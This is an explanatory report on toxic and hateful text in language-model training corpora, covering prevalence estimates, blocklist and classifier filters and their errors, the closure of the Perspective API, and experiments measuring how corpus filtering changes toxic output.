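# Toxic and hateful text in AI training data: removing it, keeping it and explaining the choice

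## Toxic text in training corpora and the choices a developer has

Large language models are computer programs that write text by predicting it one small piece at a time. They learn to do this from a training corpus, a collection of text so large that developers take most of it from the public web. Some of that text is abusive, and some of it attacks whole groups, so developers have to decide what to do with it. Their decision affects how often the model writes abuse, how well it recognises abuse that people write, whose ways of speaking it learns, and how easily other developers can adapt it.

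### How abuse enters a model

Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, or from a cleaned selection such as C4 or FineWeb. For GPT-2, released in 2019, OpenAI instead collected about 8 million pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to, leaving out links from a list of sexually explicit or otherwise offensive communities. Other people later built an open replica, OpenWebText, by following links from posts with a popularity score of at least 3 and keeping English pages longer than 128 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Developers usually filter the raw text for quality, then delete duplicates, and then filter for toxicity, according to *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023).

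Pretraining, the largest stage of training, comes next. The model receives a stretch of text from the corpus and gives every possible next token a probability. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next token more likely. Many repetitions produce a base model, which can continue almost any text in the manner of the corpus. In post-training, developers train the base model further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of material, such as example answers or people's preferences between two answers, until it behaves like an assistant.

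The pretraining objective treats toxic text like any other text. If insults often follow a certain kind of opening, training pushes a model to predict them there because doing so reduces its errors. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) had five models generate text without a prompt and scored the output for toxicity from 0 to 1. For every model, the most toxic of 100 texts had an expected score above 0.5. GPT-1, which was trained on books containing a good deal of toxic text, reached high scores in the fewest attempts, while a model set to write in the style of Wikipedia scored well below the rest. The models differed in more than their training data, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits what one would expect from how they learn.

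### Toxic text, hate speech and profanity

"Toxic text" is the broadest term in use and covers rude, disrespectful or hateful language. "Only an idiot would ask that" is toxic, but it is not hate speech, which targets people for a protected characteristic such as religion, ethnicity or disability. "People of that faith should not live here" is hate speech, although every word in it is polite. Profanity depends only on vocabulary, so "The damn printer has jammed again" is profane even though it insults nobody. A filter that looks only for bad words will flag the sentence about the printer and miss the one about faith.

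A text can also discuss abuse without being abusive. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) call such text "topical" and distinguish it from toxic text. A news report on a riot and a medical page on suicide prevention are topical, whereas a page that urges violence or self-harm is toxic.

Most of the experiments on this subject measure toxicity with the Perspective API, a free online service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw has run since 2017. Perspective API's *How it Works* page defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and "likely to make someone leave a discussion". The service returns a toxicity score between 0 and 1, along with separate scores for attributes such as insult, threat, profanity and identity attack, which is the closest of these to hate speech. The service's last day is 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's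 *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

Jigsaw's definition depends on how a reader reacts, which varies from reader to reader. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, surveyed 17,280 people about comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had been harassed were more likely than others to call a given comment toxic. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, add that judgements vary with the rater's cultural background and the context the rater imagines. They name sarcasm and political discontent as hard cases.

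Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, go further and question the definition of toxicity. They cite an experiment in which people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds, which seems to conflict with the idea that toxicity drives readers away. They also point out that the people who labelled Jigsaw's training comments could mark a comment as toxic for either its rudeness or its likely effect, while the published definition requires both.

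Researchers also disagree about what the score means. Gehman and colleagues, and later Welbl and colleagues, read it as the probability that a text is toxic, so a text scoring 0.7 is more likely to be toxic than one scoring 0.5, but not necessarily more severely toxic. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a set in which half the texts were toxic, unlike any real corpus. The objection has some merit. Suppose that one document in fifty is toxic and that the documents otherwise resemble Jigsaw's set. By Bayes' rule, a document scoring 0.5 then has a 2% chance of being toxic, and one scoring 0.9 has a chance of about 16%. However, Gehman and colleagues read 100 documents from OpenWebText themselves and agreed with the scores 88% of the time. That sample is too small to estimate a rate of a few per cent reliably.

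### How much toxic text corpora hold

Gehman and colleagues found that 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's corpus scored 0.5 or more for toxicity, compared with 2.1% in OpenWebText, a replica of that corpus. GPT-2's corpus had the higher share even though OpenAI had excluded offensive Reddit communities. At least 63,000 of its documents had also been shared in communities that Reddit has since banned or restricted.

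Estimates of the toxic share vary between corpora, and between methods applied to the same corpus. C4 shows this most clearly because several groups have examined it. Welbl and colleagues put its toxic share at 0.6%, using Perspective and the 0.5 threshold. Mendu and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label a million of its pages for five kinds of harm and arrived at 2.1%. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) reports 0.01% with a word list and 5.75% with a sentence-level classifier. The word-list figure is so low because C4's makers had already used a similar list to delete pages. For MassiveText, the corpus behind DeepMind's model Gopher, *Scaling Language Models* (2021) gives 0.8%, measured on short passages.

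| Corpus | What counted as toxic | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's corpus | Documents scoring 0.5 or more on Perspective | 4.3% | Gehman and colleagues |
| OpenWebText | Documents scoring 0.5 or more on Perspective | 2.1% | Gehman and colleagues |
| BooksCorpus (GPT-1) | Sentences rated toxic by Perspective | 9.1% | Gehman and colleagues |
| MassiveText (Gopher) | Passages of up to 100 tokens above 0.5 on Perspective | 0.8% | *Scaling Language Models* |
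| C4 | Documents scoring 0.5 or more on Perspective | 0.6% | Welbl and colleagues |
| C4 | Pages with any of five harms, by GPT-4o | 2.1% | Mendu and colleagues |
| C4 | Sentence classifier | 5.75% | *What's In My Big Data?* |
| C4 | Word list | 0.01% | *What's In My Big Data?* |
| FineWeb | Pages with any of five harms, by GPT-4o | 3.9% | Mendu and colleagues |
| Common Crawl | Pages with any of five harms, by GPT-4o | 4.1% | Mendu and colleagues |

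Such a percentage therefore means little without its method. Estimates for hateful text alone vary just as widely. Mendu and colleagues classify 0.2% to 0.3% of pages in three corpora as hate and violence. More than half of what they call toxic in Common Crawl is sexual content. Perspective's identity-attack score flags 5.0% of GPT-2's training documents and 5.5% of OpenWebText. The corpora differ, but probably not by a factor of twenty, and most of the gap likely comes from the measurement methods.

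Toxic text seems to be a small minority of a typical web corpus. The lowest classifier-based figure for a whole corpus may be the 0.2% of documents that *BeanCounter* (2024) cites for one of Meta's Llama models. A small share can still be a lot of text. In GPT-2's corpus of 8 million documents, which is tiny by present standards, 4.3% is about 340,000 documents.

### Four choices

A developer can remove toxic text before training with a toxicity filter, which scores every document and deletes those above a threshold, or with a blocklist, which deletes every page that contains a listed word or comes from a listed address. Once the model is trained, the developer cannot undo the effect of the removal without further training.

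The developer can also keep the text unaltered and accept that the base model will be able to write similar text. Every developer does this to some extent, because toxic content remains in corpora after the usual filtering by word and web address, as *Safety Pretraining* (2025) notes.

A third option is to keep the text but present it to the model differently. The developer might put a marker at the start of each toxic document, so that the model learns to associate the marker with abuse and users can later ask for non-toxic text. The developer could also have another model rewrite the document or surround it with an explanation of what is wrong with it. *Safety Pretraining* reports that rewriting and added context significantly reduced the harmful content in each part of its corpus.

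Finally, the developer can keep the text and suppress toxic output later. Post-training can teach the model to avoid abuse, and a separate program can screen what the model writes. Activation steering, a more recent method, shifts the model's internal activations along a chosen direction while it writes. A developer can also combine these options, for example by deleting the worst documents and relying on post-training for the rest.

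The first reason to remove toxic text is to protect the people who read a model's output. Smith, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook*, warn that a public chatbot trained on hate speech may produce it unprompted, and that such output can offend or distress readers and incite hatred or violence. The argument for removal is that a model that has seen less abuse should write less of it, and that removal should work better than instructing a model not to produce what it has learned. A developer may also have legal reasons to remove toxic text. Germany, for instance, passed an act in 2017 that obliged online platforms to take down clearly illegal content, and a company may not want to store or reproduce such text. Duties on platforms do not automatically extend to a training corpus, so the legal argument needs to be made country by country.

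Those who favour retention reply that a model has to know abuse in order to recognise it. Smith and colleagues accept this for hate-speech detection, which needs hateful examples, and they observe that swear words are a normal part of written language, so a corpus without them is a less faithful record of how people write. Retention may also protect minorities, because filters wrongly remove a good deal of African American English and much harmless writing about gay people. Supporters also argue that someone who wants to turn the model into a moderation tool, or to use it on historical documents, may need the knowledge that a filter took away. Researchers can test all of these claims by training models on different corpora and comparing the results.

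### Two test sets

Such comparisons need a common yardstick, and two test sets recur throughout the research. RealToxicityPrompts measures toxic generation, the tendency of a model to write toxic text. To build it, Gehman and colleagues scored sentences from OpenWebText with Perspective and drew 25,000 from each quarter of the scale. They cut each sentence in half and kept the first half as a prompt. About 22,000 of the prompts are toxic in themselves and 77,000 are not. The model under test continues each prompt 25 times, with up to 20 tokens each time, and Perspective scores the continuations. Two numbers come out:

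- Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among the 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts.
- Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more.

Both numbers describe a model's worst behaviour over many attempts, not its usual behaviour. GPT-2's toxicity probability of 0.48 on non-toxic prompts is the chance that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic, not the share of continuations that are toxic. If each continuation had the same independent chance of being toxic, a chance of only 2.6% would be enough to give 0.48, because 1 − (1 − 0.026)^25 ≈ 0.48.

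Scores on the test also depend on the version of Perspective used. Hartmann and colleagues cite a rescoring in which a later version labelled 49% fewer prompts toxic. Results from different years are therefore hard to compare, and after Perspective shuts down, nobody will be able to use it to score new models.

*ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) measures toxicity identification, the ability to tell toxic text from other text. It contains 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, roughly half toxic and half benign. The researchers showed the language model GPT-3 example sentences about each group and collected the similar sentences it wrote. Because 98.2% of the statements contain no slur or swear word, a word list is of little use on them. In one benign statement, a woman recalls starting to wear a head scarf at twelve because her mother called it a duty; raters gave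 it 1.3 for harm on a scale from 1 to 5. Another statement, that an article on LGBTQ+ issues need not mention trans people, sounds just as mild, but raters gave it at least 4.

ToxiGen's labels are less reliable than its size suggests, because each statement takes the label of the examples that prompted it. When Hartvigsen and colleagues had people check a sample of GPT-3's ordinary output, 95.2% of the statements from benign prompts were benign, but only 67.7% of those from toxic prompts were toxic. A subset of 792 statements with human ratings is a more reliable test, but all three raters agreed on only 55% of them, which limits what anyone can conclude from a small difference between two models on this test.

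## How filters find toxic text and where they err

A developer that wants to remove toxic text from a corpus cannot have people read it all. Reading the 8 million documents in GPT-2's training data, at a minute each, would take one person about 75 years of full-time work, and current corpora are far larger. A program has to sort the text using something simpler than a reader's judgement: the words in a text, the web address it came from, a classifier's score, or the text's effect on another language model.

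### Lists of words and addresses

Blocklists take the least computing power of any filter. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) reports that C4's makers deleted every page containing any word on a public list of "bad words". The list came from the picture agency Shutterstock, which used it to keep certain words out of its search suggestions and recommendations. In *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words*, the company calls the choice of words subjective and gives its test as "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" That test is sensible for search suggestions, where wrongly blocking a word does almost no harm, but in a corpus filter the same mistake deletes a page.

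*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examined what C4 lost this way. Its authors drew 100,000 of the deleted pages at random and grouped them by vocabulary into 50 clusters. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law or politics. Some of those pages may still have been abusive, so the other 69% is not an error rate, but the list clearly removed a good deal of ordinary writing. (The losses also fell unevenly on different groups of writers.)

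Many listed words have an innocent meaning. The filter for the Dutch model *Fietje* (2024) deleted every document containing "zak", an insult that is also the normal word for a bag. Its developers knowingly accepted this because they were continuing the training of an existing model and cared more about clean text than about coverage. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) found "bitch" many times in a collection of historical newspapers, always for a female dog or other animal. They also describe a milder rule from the multilingual corpus ROOTS, which removed a text only if a high proportion of its words were typical of pornographic spam, so a long medical article can survive it.

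Address blocklists exclude pages without examining their text. FineWeb and the training data for Meta's Llama 3 models leave out pages from listed sites. Arnett and colleagues point out that this removes pornography more effectively than other offensive text, which appears on all kinds of sites. *Dolma* (2024) reports excluding 26,123 communities from the Reddit part of its open corpus, by merging existing lists of banned communities and adding any community where users had tagged more than 10% of posts as unsuitable for work. This method also removes harmless posts in those communities and misses abusive posts elsewhere.

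### Classifiers and thresholds

A trained classifier takes more of the text into account. People label comments as toxic or not, and a program fits a model to the labels. Perspective is one such classifier. Dolma's developers trained two of their own, one for hate and one for sexual or otherwise unsuitable content, using Jigsaw's public set of labelled comments and fastText, a simple method that runs fast enough for billions of sentences.

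The developers also tried two thresholds. At 0.4 the filters removed 5.5% to 7.3% of the text, and at 0.0004 they removed 29.1% to 34.9%. Most sentences scored close to 0 or close to 1, so the developers used the low threshold to catch anything even slightly toxic. Small test models did better on benchmarks after the heavier filtering, but the developers chose 0.4 because the lower threshold would have left them short of text.

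A lower threshold catches more toxic text but also flags more harmless text. Suppose that 4% of one million documents are toxic, and that a filter catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 36,000 of the 40,000 toxic documents and 48,000 of the 960,000 harmless ones. More than half of the 84,000 flagged documents are harmless, even though both error rates look low. The next table adds a more cautious filter and a cleaner corpus, again with invented rates and one million documents.

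| Toxic share of corpus | Toxic documents caught | Harmless documents wrongly flagged | Total flagged | Harmless among the flagged | Toxic documents left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 90% | 5% | 84,000 | 48,000 (57%) | 4,000 |
| 4% | 70% | 1% | 37,600 | 9,600 (26%) | 12,000 |
| 1% | 90% | 5% | 58,500 | 49,500 (85%) | 1,000 |

For such a filter, researchers usually report recall, the share of toxic documents it catches, and precision, the share of flagged documents that are toxic. In the first row, recall is 90% and precision is 43%. Precision falls as toxic text becomes rarer, so a filter tested on a set that is half toxic will be less precise on the web, where toxic text is rarer.

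A filter's errors tend to be concentrated in particular subjects and ways of writing, so a filter that removes 5% of harmless documents overall may remove much more than 5% of the harmless documents in those groups. If the errors were random, losing 5% would hardly matter, since a web corpus has plenty of similar pages.

### Using a language model as the detector

Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, started from the observation that a language model should find a hateful sentence more probable after a hateful text than after a recipe. Their method, developed at the company Cohere, has four steps:

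1. Train a language model on the corpus. Theirs had 1.5 billion parameters and learned from 366 gigabytes of web text.
2. Write "trigger phrases", short statements typical of the rhetoric to remove. One of theirs was "Social justice warriors hate the white race."
3. Take an excerpt *d* from the start of each document, put a trigger phrase *t* after it, and have the model compute log p(*t* | *d*), the logarithm of the probability it gives the phrase after that excerpt. The result is negative, and the closer it is to zero, the better the phrase fits.
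4. Repeat this for every phrase, keep each document's highest score, and delete the documents that score above a threshold.

With a threshold of −4.0, applied after a word blocklist, the corpus shrank by 3.7%. Models trained on what remained wrote less toxic text.

Eleven of their colleagues checked the ranking by reading samples. They judged 9.43% of the documents that the method proposed to remove (the top 10% of scores) to be harmful, about fourteen times the 0.66% rate among the documents to keep. However, 83.16% of the proposed removals were harmless, and another 5.86% discussed hateful views or argued against them. If the two samples represent exactly a tenth and nine tenths of the corpus, the top tenth held about 61% of all the harmful documents. The −4.0 threshold selected a smaller share of documents, so its precision was probably better.

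The method is attractive because a developer can define what to remove by writing a few sentences, with no labelled examples. It also flagged mostly different documents from those Perspective flagged. But models of 128 and 355 million parameters did not find the relevant text reliably, and phrases about politics worked better than phrases about sexism or homophobia. The excerpt and phrase together could be no longer than 384 tokens, so abuse further down a page did not affect its score. Ngo and colleagues also warn that a censor could write trigger phrases to remove opposing speech.

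### Documents, sentences and spans

A filter can delete much more text than it scores. C4's filter deleted a whole page for a single word, and Ngo and colleagues deleted a whole document based on its opening. Dolma's classifiers score each sentence separately and remove only the sentences they flag. Developers can also remove part of a sentence, as Dolma's developers did with personal details such as email addresses. If a document had five or fewer of these details, they replaced each one with a placeholder. If it had more, they deleted the whole document.

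Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit that Hartmann and colleagues say its published documentation omits. Anyone who submitted a whole web page got a score for only the first paragraph or so. When Mendu and colleagues tested Perspective on web pages, they split each page into 500-character chunks and gave the page the score of its highest-scoring chunk, with a threshold of 0.4.

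That rule penalizes long texts. A novel of 500,000 characters makes 1,000 chunks. Suppose 999 of them score 0.05 and the chunk with the book's one violent scene scores 0.9. The novel then scores 0.9, and the filter deletes all of it because of a thousandth of the text. Averaging over the chunks would give about 0.05 and keep the book, but it would also keep a long, mostly bland page with one passage calling for violence. *Dolma* notes that Meta averaged scores over lines when it measured toxicity in the Llama 2 corpus.

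Even a book with no such scene can be wrongly flagged, because the chance of a false alarm grows with length. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless sentence in 1,000, independently each time, a page of 20 sentences has a 2% chance of at least one false alarm, and a book of 5,000 sentences has a chance of over 99%. *What's In My Big Data?* counted a document as toxic if any one sentence was flagged, so the 5.75% of C4 documents it counted as toxic probably includes some long, harmless ones.

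Removing single sentences avoids this but causes other errors. If someone quotes an insult to answer it, deleting the insult leaves the reply without the words it responds to. Filtering by sentence can also miss abuse that only becomes apparent over several sentences, none of which would score high alone.

### Text that expresses hate and text that discusses it

Most of these methods respond to vocabulary and subject, and a report about hatred shares much of both with hateful text. A court report, for instance, may quote a racist threat in full.

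Mendu and colleagues apply their distinction between topical and toxic text separately to five harms: hate and violence, ideological harm, sexual content, illegal activities and self-inflicted harm. They label each page safe, topical or toxic for each harm. Under illegal activities, a tutorial on ethical hacking is topical and a guide to fraud is toxic. Under ideological harm, a study of why people believe conspiracy theories is topical and a page spreading false health claims is toxic.

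By their count, toxic pages in the hate and violence category make up only 0.2% to 0.3% of each corpus, while topical pages make up 1.2% of Common Crawl, 2.8% of C4 and 3.5% of FineWeb. That is roughly six to twelve pages about hate or violence for every page that promotes it, so a filter that cannot tell them apart will mostly delete journalism, history and criticism.

Mendu and colleagues wrote detailed instructions for GPT-4o to separate the two automatically, and tested them on 491 pages that two experts had labelled. GPT-4o identified toxic pages with a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.79. Perspective, which covers fewer of the five harms, scored 0.80 and 0.51. For hate and violence alone, GPT-4o's precision fell to 0.73 and its recall to 0.61, which the researchers attribute to pages that only report a hateful incident or statement. The instructions depended heavily on the model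 they were written for. With them, Google's Gemini 2 Flash reached a recall of 0.55, and a 32-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek only 0.03.

GPT-4o is too expensive to run over a whole corpus, so the researchers used its labels on 253,000 pages to train a small classifier, HarmFormer. It processes up to 1,024 tokens of a page and labels the page for each type of harm. On sexual content its precision was 0.92 and its recall 0.88, but on hate and violence its precision was 0.59 and its recall 0.44, and most of the false alarms were again pages that reported on such content. These figures measure agreement with GPT-4o's labels, which contain errors of the same kind. It seems right to distinguish expressing hate from reporting it, but a filter cheap enough to run over a whole corpus still does this badly.

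### A classifier for old and multilingual text

Classifiers trained on recent web comments do even worse on old books. Arnett and colleagues at the French company PleIAs were working on Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain text, mostly books and newspapers from the 18th and 19th centuries. Much of it contains scanning errors. An existing classifier gave higher toxicity scores to passages with many capital letters and to passages with words such as "fear" and "army". Public-domain text is also scarce, so careless deletion does more harm than it would with web text.

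They built an open replacement, Celadon. They scored 15 passages by hand for violence and four kinds of discrimination (by race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and ability), each on a scale from 0 for an objective mention to 3 for open promotion of hatred or violence. They compared three language models with these scores. Claude 3 Haiku often refused or scored too high, GPT-3.5 scored too low, and Llama 3.1 came closest. They had Llama label two million passages in nine languages and trained Celadon on about 640,000 of them. Celadon is about 40 times faster.

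Celadon's five scores are added together to decide what happens to a passage. A passage stays unchanged if its total is 3 or less and no single score is above 2. It gets a content warning if the total is 4 to 6, or if one score is 3 and the rest are 0. If the total is 7 or more, a language model rewrites the passage. A battle scene that scores 3 for violence and 0 for everything else therefore stays in the corpus with a warning, whereas a rule that used only the highest score would have deleted it.

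On unseen passages, Celadon reproduced Llama's labels with 70% to 75% accuracy on each dimension, weighted to allow for the rarity of the higher scores. Those labels rest on only 15 hand-scored passages, so nobody knows how well Celadon agrees with human readers. The classifier, the labelled passages and the instructions to Llama are public, so others can measure that agreement. Nearly all of Celadon's languages are Western European.

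### Commercial services err in both directions

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five services that companies use to screen online comments. They sent more than five million queries and compared the answers with human labels from four datasets. The clearest contrast is between ToxiGen, described earlier, which holds mostly implicit hate without slurs, and HateXplain, which holds short, explicit posts written by people.

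| Service | ToxiGen: harmless text flagged | ToxiGen: hate missed | HateXplain: harmless text flagged | HateXplain: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.2% | 51.9% | 44.2% | 20% |
| Google Natural Language | 39.1% | 35.5% | 76.8% | 4% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 5.6% | 33.2% | 41.1% | 8.9% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 16.4% | 63.9% | 61.2% | 10.3% |
| Perspective API | 1.2% | 75.4% | 42.3% | 20.6% |

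Perspective missed three quarters of the implicit hate and flagged two fifths of the harmless posts in HateXplain. (One figure looks doubtful. The audit gives OpenAI an accuracy of 70.3% on ToxiGen, which would mean that it missed about 54% of the hate, not 33.2%.)

Part of the problem is the threshold. The audit also reports how often a service scored a randomly chosen hateful sentence higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Perspective did so 82.9% of the time on ToxiGen, although its accuracy was only 61.6%. It ranked the sentences fairly well, but most of the hateful ones scored below the threshold. A lower threshold would have caught more of them but also flagged more harmless sentences.

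To find out why the services failed, Hartmann and colleagues masked words in misclassified sentences, measured how the score changed, and sorted about 2,000 errors by cause. Words such as "gay" and "jews" led the services to flag harmless sentences. Descriptive statements accounted for 9% to 35% of the false alarms, depending on the service, and replies to hate speech for another 6% to 9%. Implicit hate made up 19% to 28% of the missed sentences, and pleasant words such as "lucky" and "health" lowered some scores. The two coders were unsure about 9% to 18% of the cases and sometimes agreed with the service rather than the dataset's label, so some of the counted errors are not real errors.

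These rates are better evidence of what a filter would do to the part of a web corpus that discusses groups often targeted by hate than of what it would do to the whole corpus. The test sentences mostly concern those groups, where mistakes are most likely, while the average web page does not discuss them.

### The end of the Perspective API

Jigsaw is closing Perspective at the end of 2026 and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. It stopped taking requests for access in February 2026 and says there is now less demand for a separate tool of this kind. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann and colleagues classified 223 papers by how they used Perspective. Of these, 29 used it to filter training data and 61 used it to evaluate language models.

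Repeating such studies was already hard, because Jigsaw retrained the model without numbering its versions. The rescoring of RealToxicityPrompts mentioned earlier also changed the ranking of 37 models on a widely used benchmark. After the closure, nobody will be able to run an old Perspective filter on a new corpus. Checking which documents the filter removed from an old corpus will be possible only if someone kept the scores.

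Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. Users can compare a new classifier with Perspective on the same texts. The archive contains scores and identifiers but not the texts themselves, so users have to fetch the originals, and some social media posts may no longer be available.

None of the obvious replacements for Perspective is equivalent to it. Detoxify is open, but it was trained on Jigsaw's data and covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's eighteen. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but OpenAI may change the model behind it, as Jigsaw did with Perspective. Open-weight classifiers such as Llama Guard follow a written policy, so results from two studies can be compared only if both used the same model and policy.

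The older experiments are still largely useful. If researchers scored a filtered and an unfiltered model with the same version of Perspective, the difference between the scores is evidence about filtering, subject to Perspective's biases. But if the researchers also used Perspective to choose which text to remove, the filter and the test miss the same kinds of abuse, so a model can score well while still writing them.

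## What removal does to the text a model writes

The case for removal assumes that a model's toxic output comes from its corpus. *Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models* (2022) compared five models trained on the same corpus, ranging from 126 million to 530 billion parameters. All five had a toxicity probability between 0.57 and 0.59 on RealToxicityPrompts, which suggests that model size matters little and that the level of toxicity depends on the corpus. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) reports that a base model's toxicity keeps rising as developers add toxic text to its pretraining corpus.

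Removal cannot eliminate toxic output, however. Filters miss much implicit hate, and the model learns from what remains. A user can also put abuse in the prompt, and a model that has learned to continue text in the same style will tend to produce more of it. Models can also form insults from words they learned in harmless text. Welbl and colleagues gave their raters the example "Poor people don't deserve to live in nice houses". The words "in nice houses" are innocuous, and replacing them with "in squalor" makes the sentence benign. A filter could not remove the words that make up that insult without removing a large part of ordinary English.

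### Further training on non-toxic text

Gehman and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-2 by continuing the finished model's pretraining on about 150,000 non-toxic documents from OpenWebText. They did the same to a second copy with toxic documents. The table shows the toxicity probability, which is the chance that at least one of 25 generated texts is toxic.

| Model | No prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
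|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| GPT-2, further trained on non-toxic text | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| GPT-2, further trained on toxic text | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| GPT-2, unable to write words on a blocklist | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.81 |

The same kind of training moved the model in opposite directions depending on the text, which is good evidence that the text is responsible. Blocking bad words helped much less, as one would expect if abusive text often contains none. A method called PPLM, which adjusts the model's internal values as it writes, scored lower than further training (0.05, 0.17 and 0.49). But each text took 14 seconds to generate, so the researchers drew only 10 per prompt instead of 25, and drawing fewer texts lowers the score on its own.

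Given a toxic prompt, the model further trained on non-toxic text still had a 0.59 probability of producing at least one toxic continuation in a set, down from 0.88. If continuations are independent, the chance that any single one is toxic fell from 8.1% to 3.5%. The training therefore cut the rate of toxic continuations by more than half, although the reported probability fell by only a third.

Gehman and colleagues found 327 prompts that drew at least one continuation scoring 0.9 for toxicity from every model they tested, including the detoxified ones. These prompts tended to be toxic themselves, or to contain an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase such as "full of". Without a prompt, the model set to write in the style of Wikipedia did much better than the others. With prompts, its toxicity probability was close to GPT-2's, at 0.44 on non-toxic prompts and 0.82 on toxic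 ones. The researchers describe this model as trained only on Wikipedia, but it had also learned from web text, so the result is better evidence of how much prompts affect output than of what a clean corpus does.

Further training also reduces toxic output less in larger models. Wang, Ping and colleagues had models generate text, then trained them on the least toxic half. This cut toxic output by 37% in a model of about 8 billion parameters but by only 27% in one with 530 billion. That is a reason to remove toxic text before pretraining, though they did not test whether a model trained from scratch on filtered text would do better.

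### Filtering the whole corpus

Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind scored the documents in C4 with Perspective, deleted those above a threshold, and trained a model of 1.4 billion parameters from scratch on the rest. They did this with three thresholds and compared the resulting models with one trained on all of C4.

| Documents deleted | Share of C4 left | No prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
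|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| Scores above 0.2 | 85% | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| Scores above 0.1 | 57% | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Scores above 0.05 | 22% | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.41 |

Filtering substantially lowered toxicity probability, and stronger filtering mostly lowered it further. Deleting the first 15% of the corpus produced more than half of the fall on both kinds of prompt, and deleting another 63% produced the rest.

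All three thresholds are very low compared with the 0.7 to 0.9 that Welbl and colleagues consider advisable for content moderation. Only 0.6% of C4 scores 0.5 or more, so about 96% of the documents that even the mildest filter deleted scored below 0.5, and most of them were probably harmless. The experiment therefore shows what drastic filtering can achieve, but it is weak evidence about a filter that removes only the worst 1% of a corpus.

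Some of the remaining toxicity came from the test itself. Its 20-token limit can cut a harmless word down to "ass", which may set off the classifier. Welbl and colleagues repeated the test with up to 100 tokens and no unfinished sentences. On non-toxic prompts, the most heavily filtered model's toxicity probability dropped from 0.17 to 0.04, while the unfiltered model's dropped only from 0.44 to 0.37.

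Screening the model's output reduced toxicity more than filtering the training corpus did. When a separate classifier checked the unfiltered model's output and allowed it up to four attempts, the toxicity probability was 0.05 on non-toxic prompts and 0.31 on toxic ones. Both were lower than with the most heavily filtered model, and screening achieved this without removing any training text. Combining the two methods lowered the probabilities to 0.01 and 0.08.

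### What human raters thought of the output

The automatic scores had become so low that Welbl and colleagues doubted whether further reductions meant anything, so they had people rate the text. They sampled 300 continuations per model, oversampling those with high Perspective scores, and corrected for this when calculating averages. At least three raters from a pool of 49 judged whether each continuation added to the toxicity of its prompt.

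On average, people also judged the detoxified models' text to be less toxic, and their ratings fell roughly in line with Perspective's scores. With tweets as prompts, the average human rating fell from about 0.10 for the unfiltered model to about 0.03 for the most heavily filtered one. Raters found the filtered models' text almost as grammatical and comprehensible as the unfiltered model's.

However, human raters often disagreed with Perspective about individual texts with high scores. Once the researchers had detoxified the model, raters considered far fewer of the continuations scoring above 0.75 to be toxic, and after the strongest measures most of the high scores were false alarms. One such text described a beer with "a hint of spiciness" and scored 0.90. Another advertised double-bass lessons, mentioned "spiccato", a bowing technique, and scored 0.95. Both words begin with the letters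 of an ethnic slur, which may explain the scores. Many other high-scoring texts simply mentioned gay people.

Much of this is expected, because a classifier's precision falls as toxic text becomes rarer, and the detoxified models wrote little of it. Welbl and colleagues suggest that automatic metrics may have reached "an exhaustion point" for detoxified models.

The human ratings have limits too. Agreement between raters was only fair (0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and the instructions did not specify whether quoting an insult to reject it counted as toxic. Only three continuations from the model that combined all three tested methods, including PPLM, fell in the highest band of scores.

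### When the filter and the test share a classifier

Welbl and colleagues filtered C4 with Perspective because it matched the test most closely. Gehman and colleagues also used Perspective both to select text and to grade the output, as did Wang, Ping and colleagues. Using the same tool for both tends to exaggerate the benefit of removal.

Suppose that 4% of a model's output is toxic, and that a classifier would detect 3% and miss 1%. Filtering the training data with this classifier might reduce the detectable part to 0.5% and leave the rest unchanged. A test that uses the same classifier would show a fall from 3% to 0.5%, or 83%, while the true fall would be from 4% to 1.5%, or about 63%. The error grows if the filter also deletes harmless text that the classifier wrongly flags, because the model will then write less of that text and its score will improve without any reduction in toxic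 text.

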